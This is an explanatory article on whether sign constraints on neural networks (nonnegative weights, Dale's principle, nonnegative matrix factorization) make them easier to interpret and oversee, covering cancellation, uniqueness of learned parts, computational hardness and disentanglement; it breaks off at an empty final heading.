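# Would sign-constrained neural networks be easier to interpret and oversee?

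## What is a sign constraint, and what would it have to achieve?

A sign constraint is a rule that certain numbers inside a neural network may not fall below zero, or must all have the same sign. Neural networks, the programs behind most present-day artificial intelligence, work by repeating simple arithmetic a very large number of times. In an ordinary network, training can set any multiplier in that arithmetic to a positive or a negative value. Researchers in fields as different as finance and neuroscience have tried restricting these signs. One recurring reason is the hope that a person could more easily follow the resulting network.

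People currently understand very little of how neural networks work internally. Engineers design the training procedure, but they do not choose what the network learns from it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models do and what anyone understands about how they do it. They argue that safety measures based on behaviour alone can miss sophisticated failures such as deception. Most of the methods they survey are post hoc, meaning that researchers train a model in the usual way and then analyse it. Sign constraints belong to the alternative approach of building the model to be easier to understand in the first place. The survey covers several such designs, most of which limit a network to few features or few connections, but it has no heading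 for sign constraints.

### Units, weights and cancellation

A neural network is made of units, also called neurons. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a further number called the bias, and applies a fixed activation function to the total. The result is the unit's activation. A popular activation function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), defined as ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves a positive total unchanged and replaces a negative total with zero. Units are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs of the next. Training adjusts the weights and biases little by little until the outputs fit the data.

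A network with two layers of weights therefore does this to its inputs x:

h = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

y = W₂h + b₂

Here h holds the activations of the hidden units, y holds the outputs, and W₁ and W₂ are matrices (tables) of weights. Each column of W₂ lists one hidden unit's weights to all the outputs.

A ReLU unit with three inputs and no bias might have products of 50, −49 and 0.5, which add up to 1.5. The largest product is more than thirty times the total, so it hardly explains it, but without that product the total would be −48.5 and the ReLU would output zero. Without the −49, the total would be 50.5. The 0.5 is a third of the total. If the first product fell by two per cent, to 49, the output would drop by two thirds. This is an example of cancellation, in which large terms of opposite sign nearly offset each other and no single term accounts for what remains.

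The sum 0.9 + 0.4 + 0.2 is also 1.5. When no term in a sum is negative, none can be larger than the total, so each is a share of it, here 60, 27 and 13 per cent. Someone who ignores the smallest term knows exactly how much of the result they have left out. In *Towards Better Understanding of Data*, Zurada (2014) attributed the opacity of networks with even one hidden layer to "cancellations of terms" and convoluted mappings, and proposed training under constraints as a remedy.

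The argument is good, but it concerns only one sum at a time. Nobody could interpret a total made of ten thousand equal positive contributions, even though none of them cancel.

### Three families of constraint

The constraints that people have proposed fall into three families, and they restrict different numbers.

One family requires nonnegative features: the activations h may not fall below zero. Suppose that tiny pictures of two pixels are mixtures of two parts, one of which lights only the first pixel while the other lights both. The picture (2, 1) then contains one helping of each part. A two-layer network can find the helpings and rebuild the picture from them:

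h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂)

y₁ = h₁ + h₂, y₂ = h₂

The features and the weights in W₂ that rebuild the picture are all nonnegative, so the picture is a sum of parts with nothing subtracted (a parts-based representation). But W₁ contains a −1, because the network has to subtract the other part's light to work out how much of the first part is present. Nonnegative matrix factorization (NMF) restricts the same numbers. It approximates a table of nonnegative data by the product of two smaller nonnegative tables, one listing the parts and the other the amounts, but it does not restrict the weights that a network would need to work out the amounts.

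A looser version restricts only h. Every hidden layer of ReLU units already satisfies it, since a ReLU never outputs a negative number. Nonnegative features alone therefore guarantee little, because the next layer can produce 50 − 49 just as easily as before if the weights in W₂ can have either sign.

In a nonnegative-weight network, by contrast, W₁ and W₂ are both free of negative entries. *Why do networks have inhibitory/negative connections?* (2022) gives the standard definition, which leaves the biases unconstrained and asks that the activation function never decrease. For example:

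h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), h₂ = ReLU(x₂)

y = 2h₁ + h₂

If either input rises, neither hidden sum can fall. The ReLU cannot turn a rise into a fall, and the output adds up the results with positive weights, so y cannot fall either. A function with this property is called monotone, and *Size and depth of monotone neural networks* (Mikulincer and Reichman, 2024) calls such networks monotone networks. One input can no longer subtract from another, but a negative bias can still subtract from their sum. A bias of −49, for example, cancels most of a sum of 50.5. The bias stays the same whatever the inputs are, so it acts as a fixed threshold.

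The picture network above needs that power because its first hidden unit computes x₁ − x₂, which falls as x₂ rises. No network with nonnegative weights can compute this. In general, a network with nonnegative weights can recover the exact amounts of the parts only if each part lights at least one pixel that no other part lights.

Dale networks, the remaining family, allow negative weights but sort them by sender. All the outgoing weights of a unit share one sign, so the unit is either excitatory (it only pushes others up) or inhibitory (it only pushes them down). With two inputs and two outputs:

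h₁ = ReLU(x₁), h₂ = ReLU(x₂)

y₁ = 2h₁ − 3h₂, y₂ = h₁ − h₂

The column of W₂ that belongs to h₁ is all positive, and the column that belongs to h₂ is all negative. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Dale's Principle as an Inductive Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, write the usual form of this constraint as W = QD, where Q is a nonnegative matrix of connection strengths and D is a diagonal matrix with a plus or minus one for each unit. The constraint also depends on the ReLU, as Li, Cornford and colleagues point out in *Learning better with Dale's Law*. If h₂ could go negative, its negative weights would have a positive effect, so the unit would sometimes excite and sometimes inhibit.

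Contributions can still cancel in a Dale network. If h₁ is 25 and h₂ is 16, then y₁ is 50 − 48 = 2. But a reader knows in advance which units subtract.

Li and colleagues also study networks that obey Dale's principle in another way. They put a group of inhibitory units between the excitatory layers and write the overall weight matrix as W = Wᴱᴱ − WᴱᴵWᴵᴱ, where all three matrices on the right are nonnegative. If an excitatory unit has a direct weight of 1 to some target, and a path through an inhibitory unit whose weights multiply to 3, its net weight is −2. Each connection keeps its sign, but the entries of W can take any sign. A network can therefore obey Dale's principle whether its layer-to-layer arithmetic is tightly restricted or as free as usual.

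| Family | What the constraint restricts | What stays free | Can one input subtract from another? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonnegative features, loose version | Activations h | W₁, W₂ and the biases | Yes |
| NMF | Features h and the rebuilding matrix W₂ | The weights that compute h | Yes, while computing h, but not while rebuilding |
| Nonnegative-weight network | Every entry of W₁ and W₂ | Biases | No |
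| Dale network, column version | The sign within each column of W₁ and W₂, and activations h | The sizes of the weights | Yes, through inhibitory units |

Authors often start from one row of this table and draw a conclusion about another. *Deep Learning of Nonnegativity-Constrained Autoencoders for Enhanced Understanding of Data* (Ayinde and Zurada, 2018) starts from the additive parts of NMF and proposes that a network's weights should be nonnegative so that people can understand its concepts more easily. That step needs its own evidence, because the parts in the two-pixel pictures are perfectly additive, yet the network that finds them has a negative weight.

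The method of imposing a constraint also varies. Ordinary training would eventually push some weights across zero. After each update, Li and colleagues reset to zero any weight that has changed sign. This leaves some weights at exactly zero, which means those connections are missing and a reader can skip them. Another method is to write a weight as eᶻ and train z, which can take any value while eᶻ stays positive. Because eᶻ never reaches zero, this method keeps every connection, even very weak ones.

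### Where the families came from

NMF grew out of work in the 1990s on environmental and other measurements that cannot be negative, and it became widely known at the end of that decade for splitting photographs of faces into parts such as noses and mouths. Monotone networks date from the same years. In *Monotonic Networks*, Sill wanted to predict corporate bond ratings, and it seemed reasonable that higher profits should never worsen a firm's rating. Sill used the exponential method and chose the sign of the weights for each input, positive where the output should rise with that input and negative where it should fall. This design made violations impossible, whereas an earlier technique had only penalized them during training. Neither line of work began as an attempt to interpret networks, though NMF was soon used for that purpose.

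The Dale network takes its name from the British physiologist Henry Dale. In a published lecture, *Pharmacology and nerve-endings*, Dale (1935) raised the possibility that the chemical transmitter at one end of a nerve cell might give a hint about transmission at the other end. He never stated a principle, according to the history in Svensson, Apergis-Schoute and colleagues (2019), *General Principles of Neuronal Co-transmission*. John Eccles, Dale's chief opponent in the long dispute over whether nerve cells signal chemically, later accepted that they do. In 1954 he and his colleagues coined the term "Dale's principle" for the claim that a neuron releases the same transmitter at all its terminals. Many readers took this to mean one transmitter per neuron, which is false of most neurons. Eccles later reworded it to say the same "substance or substances", but even that has exceptions. For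 example, some dopamine neurons release glutamate from only some of their terminals.

None of these versions mentions excitation or inhibition. A transmitter's effect depends on the receptor on the receiving neuron. *Neurotransmitter classification from electron microscopy images at synaptic sites in Drosophila melanogaster* notes that glutamate can excite or inhibit in the fruit fly. Modellers created the one-sign-per-unit rule by simplifying a rule of thumb about chemistry. It may still be a good engineering idea, but its biological origin is no reason to think it makes networks easier to interpret.

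### Four meanings of "easier to interpret and oversee"

Someone who says that a constraint would make networks easier to interpret and oversee could mean any of the following.

1. Naming: a person can say in words what a unit does, and be right.
2. Uniqueness: the parts that the network has learned are the true ones, and no other set would fit the data equally well. The technical term is identifiability, and it allows for differences in the order and scale of the parts.
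3. Circuits: a small set of units and connections explains a given behaviour.
4. Proof: an auditor can prove a bound on what the network will do, for every input in some range.

The main obstacle to naming is the polysemantic unit, which responds to several unrelated concepts. A monosemantic unit responds to only one.

A leading explanation for polysemantic units is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives an example in which a network can store three colours in two dimensions by giving red the direction (1, 0), green (−1/2, √3/2) and blue (−1/2, −√3/2).

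Two of those three directions use negative coordinates, so banning negative activations would at least rule out this arrangement. But it would not necessarily make units monosemantic. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) observe in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that rotation alone can make units polysemantic, even when there are enough dimensions for every feature and no directions overlap.

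A feature that people can describe well may also be one that the network doesn't use, as Shi and colleagues stress. They report a result about sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Versions whose feature directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. A claim about circuits therefore needs stronger evidence than a claim that a feature can be named. Someone has to intervene on the feature, by switching it off or changing its value, and measure the effect on the network's behaviour.

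Whether the set of parts is unique is a separate question. If two quite different sets rebuild the same data equally well, an analyst may find a sensible name for every part from one training run, and a second run could yield another set with equally sensible names. This is awkward for oversight because the auditor's account of the model would depend on a random starting point.

Proof is the goal that requires the least human understanding of the network. Mikulincer and Reichman point out that ordinary training may produce a network that is not monotone even when the training data are, and that checking whether a trained network is monotone is non-trivial. Nonnegative weights guarantee monotonicity in advance, even if nobody can say what any hidden unit does. The guarantee covers only monotonicity, so a lender could know that a higher income never lowers an applicant's score and still not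 know why the model rejected a particular applicant.

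## When does a nonnegative factorization find the true parts?

Much of the hope that sign constraints make models readable goes back to NMF. For a collection of photographs, each column of the data table V holds one picture and each row holds one pixel, and the two smaller tables are called W and H:

V ≈ WH

Each column of W is a part, itself a small picture. Each column of H lists how much of every part goes into one photograph. The user chooses the number of parts, r, usually far below the number of pixels or photographs. A common objective is to minimize the squared error, Σ(Vᵢⱼ − (WH)ᵢⱼ)², while keeping every entry of W and H at zero or above.

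Lee and Seung (2000), in *Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, analysed a simple way of doing this. Start from random positive tables and alternate between two updates, multiplying and dividing entry by entry:

H ← H × (WᵀV) / (WᵀWH)

W ← W × (VHᵀ) / (WHHᵀ)

The numerator in the update for H measures each part's overlap with the data, and the denominator measures its overlap with the current reconstruction. If the reconstruction is too dim where a part lies, the ratio tends to exceed one, so the amount of that part grows. Suppose the data are a single number, V = 6, with W fixed at 2 and a first guess of H = 1. The product WH is 2, which is too low. The update multiplies H by (2 × 6)/(2 × 2 × 1) = 3, and the product becomes 6.

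Because the ratios are never negative, no entry can change sign. Lee and Seung proved that the error never rises from one step to the next. The error may still settle above its minimum, so different starting points can lead to different parts.

### Faces and encyclopedia articles

A year earlier, *Learning the parts of objects by non-negative matrix factorization* (Lee and Seung, 1999) had made NMF famous with a demonstration on photographs of faces. Lee and Seung took 2,429 photographs, each 19 by 19 pixels, and extracted 49 components in several ways. One was principal component analysis (PCA), the standard factorization without sign constraints, which finds the perpendicular directions in which the data vary most. Its components were images of entire faces, some distorted, with positive and negative regions, and PCA rebuilt each photograph by adding and subtracting all 49.

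NMF instead produced small patches that looked like mouths, noses and other features, in several versions and positions. It reconstructed each photograph from only some of them. The evidence was the images, printed side by side, with no measurement of how part-like they were. The photographs were frontal views that the experimenters had aligned by hand, so noses always fell in roughly the same place.

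Lee and Seung applied the same method to word counts from 30,991 encyclopedia articles, with 200 components. The word "lead" appeared in one component alongside "metal", "copper" and "steel", and in another alongside "person", "rules" and "law". They did not expect the method to find parts in every collection, such as pictures of objects from very different viewpoints, and they did not claim that nonnegativity was enough by itself. They also noted that a neural network needs inhibitory connections to work out the amounts, which is the role of the −1 in the two-pixel network above.

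### Why ordinary factorization has no preferred axes

Every factorization faces an ambiguity. Take any invertible r × r matrix Q and slip it, with its inverse, between the factors:

V = WH = (WQ)(Q⁻¹H)

WQ is a new set of parts, Q⁻¹H is the matching set of amounts, and their product is still WH. Without sign constraints, every invertible Q gives an equally good factorization. PCA gives a definite answer only because it adds conventions that the components must be perpendicular and ranked by how much variance they capture. Any interpretation of an individual component therefore depends on those conventions as well as on the data.

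In NMF, a matrix Q is admissible only if WQ and Q⁻¹H have no negative entries, which rules out a great many matrices. Suppose each part has a pixel that no other part lights. The row of W for that pixel has a single nonzero entry, so the same row of WQ is a positive multiple of that part's row of Q. Q therefore has no negative entries. If each part also appears alone in some photograph, the same reasoning applied to H shows that Q⁻¹ has no negative entries either.

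*Theorems on Positive Data* (Laurberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2008) completes the argument with an older result that a nonnegative matrix has a nonnegative inverse only if it only reorders and rescales, in which case the parts are identifiable. For example, a matrix with rows (1, a) and (0, 1) has an inverse with rows (1, −a) and (0, 1), so both matrices are nonnegative only if a is zero.

However, *Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2022) notes that most data sets do not satisfy these strong assumptions for both factors. Without them, the new tables may still be nonnegative even if Q or its inverse contains negative numbers.

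### Two points with many answers

Consider two pictures of two pixels each, (2, 1) and (1, 2). They are sums of the parts (1, 0) and (0, 1):

(2, 1) = 2·(1, 0) + 1·(0, 1)

(1, 2) = 1·(1, 0) + 2·(0, 1)

But the pictures can also serve as their own parts, since (2, 1) = 1·(2, 1) + 0·(1, 2). The parts (3, 1) and (1, 3) work as well, because (2, 1) = ⅝·(3, 1) + ⅛·(1, 3), and swapping the two weights gives (1, 2). All of these answers are exact and nonnegative, and there are infinitely many more between them. Requiring nonnegativity rules out a part such as (1, −1), but it doesn't determine which of the remaining answers is the true one.

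If we add the picture (3, 0), which lies on the horizontal axis, the parts (2, 1) and (1, 2) no longer work, because (3, 0) = 2·(2, 1) − 1·(1, 2), which needs a subtraction. One part now has to be (1, 0), up to scale, but the other can still point anywhere between (0, 1) and (1, 2). If we also add (0, 3), on the vertical axis, the only possible parts are (1, 0) and (0, 1), up to scale.

So the two mixed pictures could not identify the parts on their own. It took pictures in which one part was completely absent.

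### A cone between the data and the axes

Donoho and Stodden's *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?* turns this kind of drawing into a general theory. Each picture is a point whose coordinates are its pixel values. Since no pixel is negative, all the points lie in the positive orthant, which is a quarter of the plane for two pixels and resembles the corner of a room for three. The nonnegative combinations of r parts fill a cone with r edges, one for each part. NMF has to find such a cone that contains every point and stays inside the orthant. The parts are unique if exactly one cone fits.

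The factorization may not be unique when every pixel in every picture is at least a little bright, because the data then sit well inside the orthant. If there are as many parts as pixels, the orthant is one valid cone, and Donoho and Stodden show that shrinking it slightly towards the diagonal gives another.

They then describe a kind of data for which the answer is unique. Each picture shows several parts, such as limbs, and each part takes one of several positions. Two conditions do most of the work:

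- Separated support: each part in each position has a pixel that lights up for it and for nothing else.
- Factorial sampling: the collection contains every combination of positions.

Under factorial sampling, each part in each position is missing from many of the pictures. Those pictures provide the points on the faces of the orthant that were needed in the two-pixel example.

Donoho and Stodden tested the theory on a set of artificial pictures called Swimmer. Each picture shows a stick figure with a torso and four limbs. Each limb can take four positions, which makes 4⁴ = 256 pictures. Using Lee and Seung's code, they recovered all 16 combinations of limb and position, but traces of the torso also appeared in several of the recovered limbs. The torso is in every picture, which violates the theory's conditions.

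*A Characterization of the Non-Uniqueness of Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations* (Pan and Doshi-Velez, 2016) explains why such ghosts are unavoidable. Every picture shows the left arm in exactly one position, so a factorization can attach the torso to all the left-arm parts and still rebuild every picture perfectly. It can also attach the torso to a leg instead, or give a third of the torso's brightness to the arm and two thirds to the leg. More data of the same kind would not settle the choice. An analyst who sees an arm with a faint torso attached might conclude that the model has learned a meaningful combination, when the attachment is arbitrary.

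Pan and Doshi-Velez also found that the theorem is missing a condition, that each part must have more than two positions. Two limbs with two positions each make four pictures and four limb parts, so NMF could just as well store each whole picture as a part. With three positions each, there are nine pictures and only six parts, so NMF can't give each picture its own part.

### Weaker conditions, and one that parts cannot escape

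Separated support turns out to be more than uniqueness requires. Laurberg and colleagues built an example with three parts and six pixels in which no pixel belongs to a single part. One part lights each pixel at full strength, another lights it at strength α, and the remaining part does not light it. The amounts follow the same pattern. The factorization is unique when α is 0.1 or 0.3, but not when it is 0.5 or 0.7. At 0.3 the data table V contains no zeros whatsoever, so zeros in the parts and amounts can be enough even when the data have none. (This does not contradict Donoho and Stodden's argument about bright pixels, because here there are fewer parts than pixels.)

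The rival answer for large α comes from the matrix Q with rows ⅓(−1, 2, 2), ⅓(2, −1, 2) and ⅓(2, 2, −1). It turns the pixel row (α, 1, 0) into

⅓(2 − α, 2α − 1, 2α + 2)

The middle entry is negative whenever α is below one half, so the nonnegativity constraint rules out this Q. When α is exactly one half, the row (0.5, 1, 0) becomes (0.5, 0, 1). A pixel that belonged mainly to the second part now belongs mainly to the third, and the fit is still exact. A modest increase in overlap between the parts is therefore enough to allow several solutions instead of one.

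In 2014 Huang and colleagues published a condition that covers such cases, which *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics* (2018) singles out as an important discovery. With three parts, each pixel's row of W can be rescaled so that its entries sum to one, then plotted as a point in a triangle. A point at a corner represents a pixel that only one part lights. Separated support requires a point at every corner. The weaker condition, called "sufficiently scattered", requires the region spanned by the points to contain the triangle's inscribed circle, and adds a mild technical requirement. *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition* (2025) extends this picture to any number of parts. *Low-Rank Matrix Factorizations with Volume-based Constraints and Regularizations* (2024) states the theorem that an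 exact factorization is unique if both W and H are sufficiently scattered and r equals the rank of V. In the six-pixel example, the points meet the condition whenever α is below one half, which agrees with what Laurberg and colleagues found.

Real data often fail to meet even this condition. According to *Bounded Simplex-Structured Matrix Factorization* (2022), the amounts H typically meet it because they contain many zeros, but the parts W often do not in applications such as imaging and recommender systems.

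Uniqueness also requires that the pixels of one part not all lie within the pixels of another, and that the pictures containing one part not all be among those containing another. If a "face" part covers every pixel of a "nose" part, one can subtract a little of the nose from the face part and add it back as extra nose whenever the face appears. Every picture stays the same and nothing becomes negative. Likewise, if hats appear only in pictures that also show heads, a hat part with a bit of head attached can reproduce the same pictures. These requirements are also sufficient when there are two parts, as *Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* notes, but not when there are three or more.

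This is a serious limitation because the things people have names for are often nested in this way. The same ambiguity can arise when researchers factorize a language model's activations, or when they rely on NMF's uniqueness theory in methods such as non-negative contrastive learning.

Small amounts of noise are less of a problem. Laurberg and colleagues proved that if the noise-free data have a unique factorization, slightly noisy data yield parts close to the true ones. They illustrated this with pictures of a man, a dog and the sun in every combination. Random noise only made the recovered parts noisy. They also tested an error that mimics real photographs, where overlapping objects hide each other and so their brightness does not add up. Once that error was large enough, NMF split the man and the dog into three nonnegative parts that still added up: the man without the overlap, the dog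 without the overlap, and the overlap itself, which is not an object.

The analyst does not have the true W and H, so cannot check them against these conditions. Pan and Doshi-Velez observe that it is generally hard to tell which of the published assumptions, if any, apply to a particular data set. Practitioners often rerun the algorithm from random starting points to see whether the parts change. This is sensible, but agreement between runs could also mean that the algorithm keeps reaching the same one of several valid answers.

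### When the parts are not local

NMF does not always produce patches like Lee and Seung's. In 2001 Stan Li and colleagues reported that on another face database, ORL, it gave components that spread over the whole face. Those photographs were less well aligned, so the result is unsurprising given the theory, because a pixel that shows a nose in one photograph and a cheek in the next cannot mark either part. Li's group added terms to the objective that favour localized parts with little overlap.

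Patrik Hoyer's version of 2004 gives the user direct control over sparseness, meaning the degree to which a few large entries dominate a list of numbers. For a list x of n numbers, Hoyer measured it as

sparseness(x) = (√n − Σ|xᵢ| / √Σxᵢ²) / (√n − 1)

This measure is 0 when all the entries are equal and 1 when only one is nonzero. The user fixes its value in advance for the parts, the amounts or both. Laurberg and colleagues cite this method as having stronger uniqueness results than plain NMF because it uses information beyond nonnegativity.

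In the two-point example, the user's choice of penalty determines which parts the factorization finds in the same data. A user who demands sparse parts will get (1, 0) and (0, 1), because (1, 0) has a sparseness of 1 and (2, 1) has a sparseness of about 0.18. A user who demands sparse amounts will get (2, 1) and (1, 2), because each picture then consists of a single part. Minimum-volume NMF, another common variant, also gives (2, 1) and (1, 2), because it finds the narrowest cone around the data.

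Using an objective that rewards local parts may be reasonable when the user knows something about the domain, but the local parts it produces are then weaker evidence about the structure of the data.

### How hard is it to compute?

Nonnegativity rules out many rival factorizations, but it also makes the search much harder. Without sign constraints, a standard method called the singular value decomposition finds the best factorization quickly. Stephen Vavasis proved that exact NMF is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the input size) unless P = NP.

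In *Computing a Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2011) studied the case where the number of parts, r, is small. For an n × m table, their algorithm's running time is at most proportional to (nm) raised to the power r²2ʳ. This is polynomial for any fixed r, but the power is already 16 for two parts and 72 for three.

They also gave a reason to think that no algorithm could do much better. An algorithm that solved exact NMF in time (nm)^o(r), where the exponent grows more slowly than r, would yield an unexpectedly fast algorithm for 3-SAT, the problem of setting true-or-false variables to satisfy a list of conditions that each involve three of them. If the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true, every algorithm for 3-SAT with k variables needs time 2^(ck) for some constant c above zero, so no such NMF algorithm exists.

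The hypothesis is false. OpenAI announced a refutation on 26 October 2026 in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, and Anthropic published another the next day in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. An internal Claude model had found the core of Anthropic's algorithm without human input. Both results come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

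Arora and colleagues' lower bound has therefore lost its support. This does not mean that a faster NMF algorithm exists, because their theorem turns a fast method for NMF into a fast method for 3-SAT, not the reverse. As Lance Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the failure of the hypothesis does not make its implications false. Vavasis's NP-hardness result is unaffected because it never depended on the hypothesis. There is also no practical effect so far. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input small enough to fit in a computer.

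These hardness results all concern the worst case. Arora and colleagues showed that if each part has a pixel that belongs to no other part, an algorithm can find such a factorization in time polynomial in n, m and r together. The brightness of such a pixel varies from picture to picture in proportion to the amount of its part, and every other pixel's brightness is a nonnegative mixture of the brightnesses of these pixels. The algorithm therefore looks for pixels whose brightness across the pictures is not a mixture of the others, and the rest of the factorization is then easy. It also tolerates some noise. In a collection of documents, a word that occurs in only one topic corresponds to such a pixel.

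Given only the original two pictures, this algorithm would return (1, 0) and (0, 1). The parts (2, 1) and (1, 2) fit those pictures just as well, but the algorithm excludes them because each lights both pixels.

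## Does nonnegativity give each neuron one meaning?

NMF returns a list of parts, but a neural network layer can spread each part over many neurons. If the next layer uses the activations only through linear weights, we can rotate them as freely as the factors of an unconstrained factorization, so nothing favours neurons that each have one meaning. Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues argue in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (2022) that we can remove this freedom by requiring nonnegative activations and penalizing large activations and large weights during training. They took both constraints from neuroscience, because a biological neuron cannot fire at a negative rate and firing uses energy. The close equivalents in machine learning are the ReLU, which makes activations nonnegative, and weight decay, a standard penalty on the sum of the squared weights.

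### The cost of staying above zero

Suppose a layer has to encode two factors (quantities that vary in the data), such as an object's position and brightness. Call them e₁ and e₂, and let them vary independently and uniformly between −1 and 1. The energy of a code is each neuron's average squared activation, summed over the neurons.

If each factor has its own neuron, both neurons need a shift of 1 to stay nonnegative:

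z₁ = e₁ + 1, z₂ = e₂ + 1

The average of e₁² is 1/3 and the shift adds 1² = 1, so each neuron costs 4/3 and the pair costs 8/3. Now rotate the code by 45 degrees, so that both neurons carry both factors:

z₁ = (e₁ + e₂)/√2 + √2, z₂ = (e₁ − e₂)/√2 + √2

The varying part of each neuron still has an average square of 1/3. But it can fall as low as −√2, when both factors are at their worst values, so the shift has to be √2, which adds 2 to the average square. Each neuron therefore uses 7/3 units of energy, and the pair uses 14/3. If negative activations were allowed, neither code would need a shift and each would use 2/3 in total, so an energy penalty alone would not favour either.

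Whittington and colleagues prove a general version. Take any number of independent factors, each with mean zero, variance σ² and a range from −a to a. Let the activations be linear in the factors, z = Me + b, where Mⱼₖ is the weight of factor k in neuron j. Fix the total variance of the neurons at C, so that the layer cannot save energy by switching itself off. With the smallest shifts that keep every neuron nonnegative, the energy is

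(1 + a²/σ²)C + a² Σⱼ Σₖ≠ₗ |Mⱼₖ||Mⱼₗ|

The first term is the same for every code. The second is zero only when each neuron has a nonzero weight for at most one factor. In the example, the first term is 8/3 and the rotation adds 2. The codes with the least energy are therefore "disentangled", here meaning that each neuron responds to at most one factor, although several neurons may share the same factor.

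A second theorem replaces the fixed variance with a more realistic requirement. The layer receives a mixture of the factors, x = De, and the next layer must be able to reconstruct x exactly with linear weights. The columns of D must be perpendicular and equally long, and the squared read-out weights must have a fixed sum. Without this fixed sum, the network could shrink its activations indefinitely and enlarge the read-out weights to compensate.

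### An exception for nonlinear codes

The published version of the second theorem was wrong. Jacob Zavatone-Veth found an error in the proof, and the corrected paper adds the assumption that the activations are linear in the factors. It also gives a counterexample that shows why the assumption is necessary. Let u = (e₁ + e₂)/√2 and v = (e₁ − e₂)/√2, and use four neurons:

ReLU(u), ReLU(−u), ReLU(v), ReLU(−v)

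The next layer can recover u exactly, because ReLU(u) − ReLU(−u) = u, and it can recover v the same way. No neuron needs a shift, and only one neuron in each pair is active at a time. Although all four neurons mix the two factors, the penalty for this code is 2/3, compared with 4/3 for the best linear code with the same total read-out weight. (The 4/3 is half the 8/3 above because the counterexample allows read-out weights with twice the sum of squares.)

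An on/off code that keeps the factors separate, with neurons such as ReLU(e₁) and ReLU(−e₁), also has an energy penalty of exactly 2/3. The penalty therefore doesn't distinguish mixed neurons from pure ones when a layer can use such pairs. This is a serious gap because ReLU networks can use them. Whittington and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence about nonlinear codes is experimental.

The exception may matter less for features that are usually absent. Dorrell, Latham and Whittington (2026), in *Convex Efficient Coding*, worked out when it pays to split a single variable I into "on" and "off" neurons. For a variable that is often zero and never negative, splitting stops being worthwhile once

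Prob(I = 0) > ⟨I⟩² / ⟨I²⟩

where the angle brackets denote averages. If a feature is absent with probability p and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1, the right-hand side is ¾(1 − p), so a single kind of neuron is best when p exceeds 3/7. Most things that people would want to name in a photograph or a text are absent far more often than that. However, the result covers one variable at a time, so it does not rule out neurons that mix several.

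### Tests with independent factors

Whittington and colleagues first trained networks with a single hidden layer of 188 neurons. The inputs were a random rotation of six independent factors, and the targets were linear functions of them. With nonnegativity and penalties on activations and weights, the hidden layer divided into groups of neurons, one for each factor. When the researchers removed any one of these constraints, the neurons mixed the factors.

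ReLU networks with five hidden layers also separated the factors, in every layer. But when the researchers cubed the inputs, so that the networks had to undo a nonlinear distortion, only the later layers separated them. This fits the theory, which applies most directly to a layer connected linearly to the output. A constrained network could therefore have readable neurons near its output and unreadable ones in earlier layers, where much of the computation happens.

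They also experimented on Shapes3D, a standard dataset of artificial images in which six known factors vary. The β-VAE, a common method for separating such factors, is a network that compresses each image into a few numbers and rebuilds the image from them. Using a ReLU to keep those numbers nonnegative improved its disentanglement score, and the researchers' own combination of constraints generally scored even higher.

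A sparsity penalty did not separate the factors in the first experiment, which suggests that a ReLU does not separate them merely by setting many activations to zero. Such a penalty usually acts on the sum of the absolute activations. For two uniform factors without shifts, that sum averages 1 when each factor has its own neuron but only about 0.94 after a 45-degree rotation, so the penalty favours mixing them. With different data, in which exactly one of six categories was present at a time, a sparsity penalty did separate the categories, just as the other constraints did.

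### Which combinations occur

Real factors are rarely independent. *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) showed that the argument doesn't require independence. The joint range of the factors, meaning which combinations of their values ever occur, matters most.

Suppose e₁ and e₂ are uniformly distributed over the diamond where |e₁| + |e₂| is at most 1. Each can still reach −1, but they can't both be extreme at once. With one neuron per factor, the varying part of each neuron's activity has an average square of 1/6 and the shift is still 1, so the average squared activity totals 7/3 for the pair. The rotated neurons never fall below −1/√2 before the shift, so each needs a shift of only 1/√2. Their average squared activity is 1/6 + 1/2 = 2/3 each, or 4/3 for the pair. Mixing now gives a much lower total, even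 though the two factors are uncorrelated.

Strongly correlated factors can also favour separate neurons. Two factors that are always −1 or 1 and agree 90 per cent of the time are strongly correlated, but all four combinations occur. A neuron that adds them therefore still needs a baseline high enough to keep its activity nonnegative when both are −1. The total mean squared activity is 4 with separate neurons and 6 with a rotated pair that encodes the factors' sum and difference.

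Dorrell and colleagues proved an exact condition for linear codes that reconstruct the factors perfectly. Measure each factor from its mean, and choose its sign so that it reaches no further below the mean than above it. With two factors, s₁ and s₂, the best code separates them if and only if every pair of nonzero weights w₁ and w₂ satisfies

(min(w₁s₁ + w₂s₂))² + 2w₁w₂⟨s₁s₂⟩ > (w₁ min s₁)² + (w₂ min s₂)²

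The first term is the squared shift that a mixed neuron needs, the terms on the right are the squared shifts for two separate neurons, and the remaining term accounts for correlation. The square passes this test, but the diamond fails it. For w₁ = w₂ = 1/√2, the right side is 1 for both shapes, while the left side is 2 for the square and 1/2 for the diamond.

The diamond also complicates the idea of "one meaning". Within it, the sum and the difference of the factors are independent, so each rotated neuron carries a single independent quantity. The energy penalty favours directions along which the data fill a rectangle, whether or not people have names for them.

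### Cutting corners from the data

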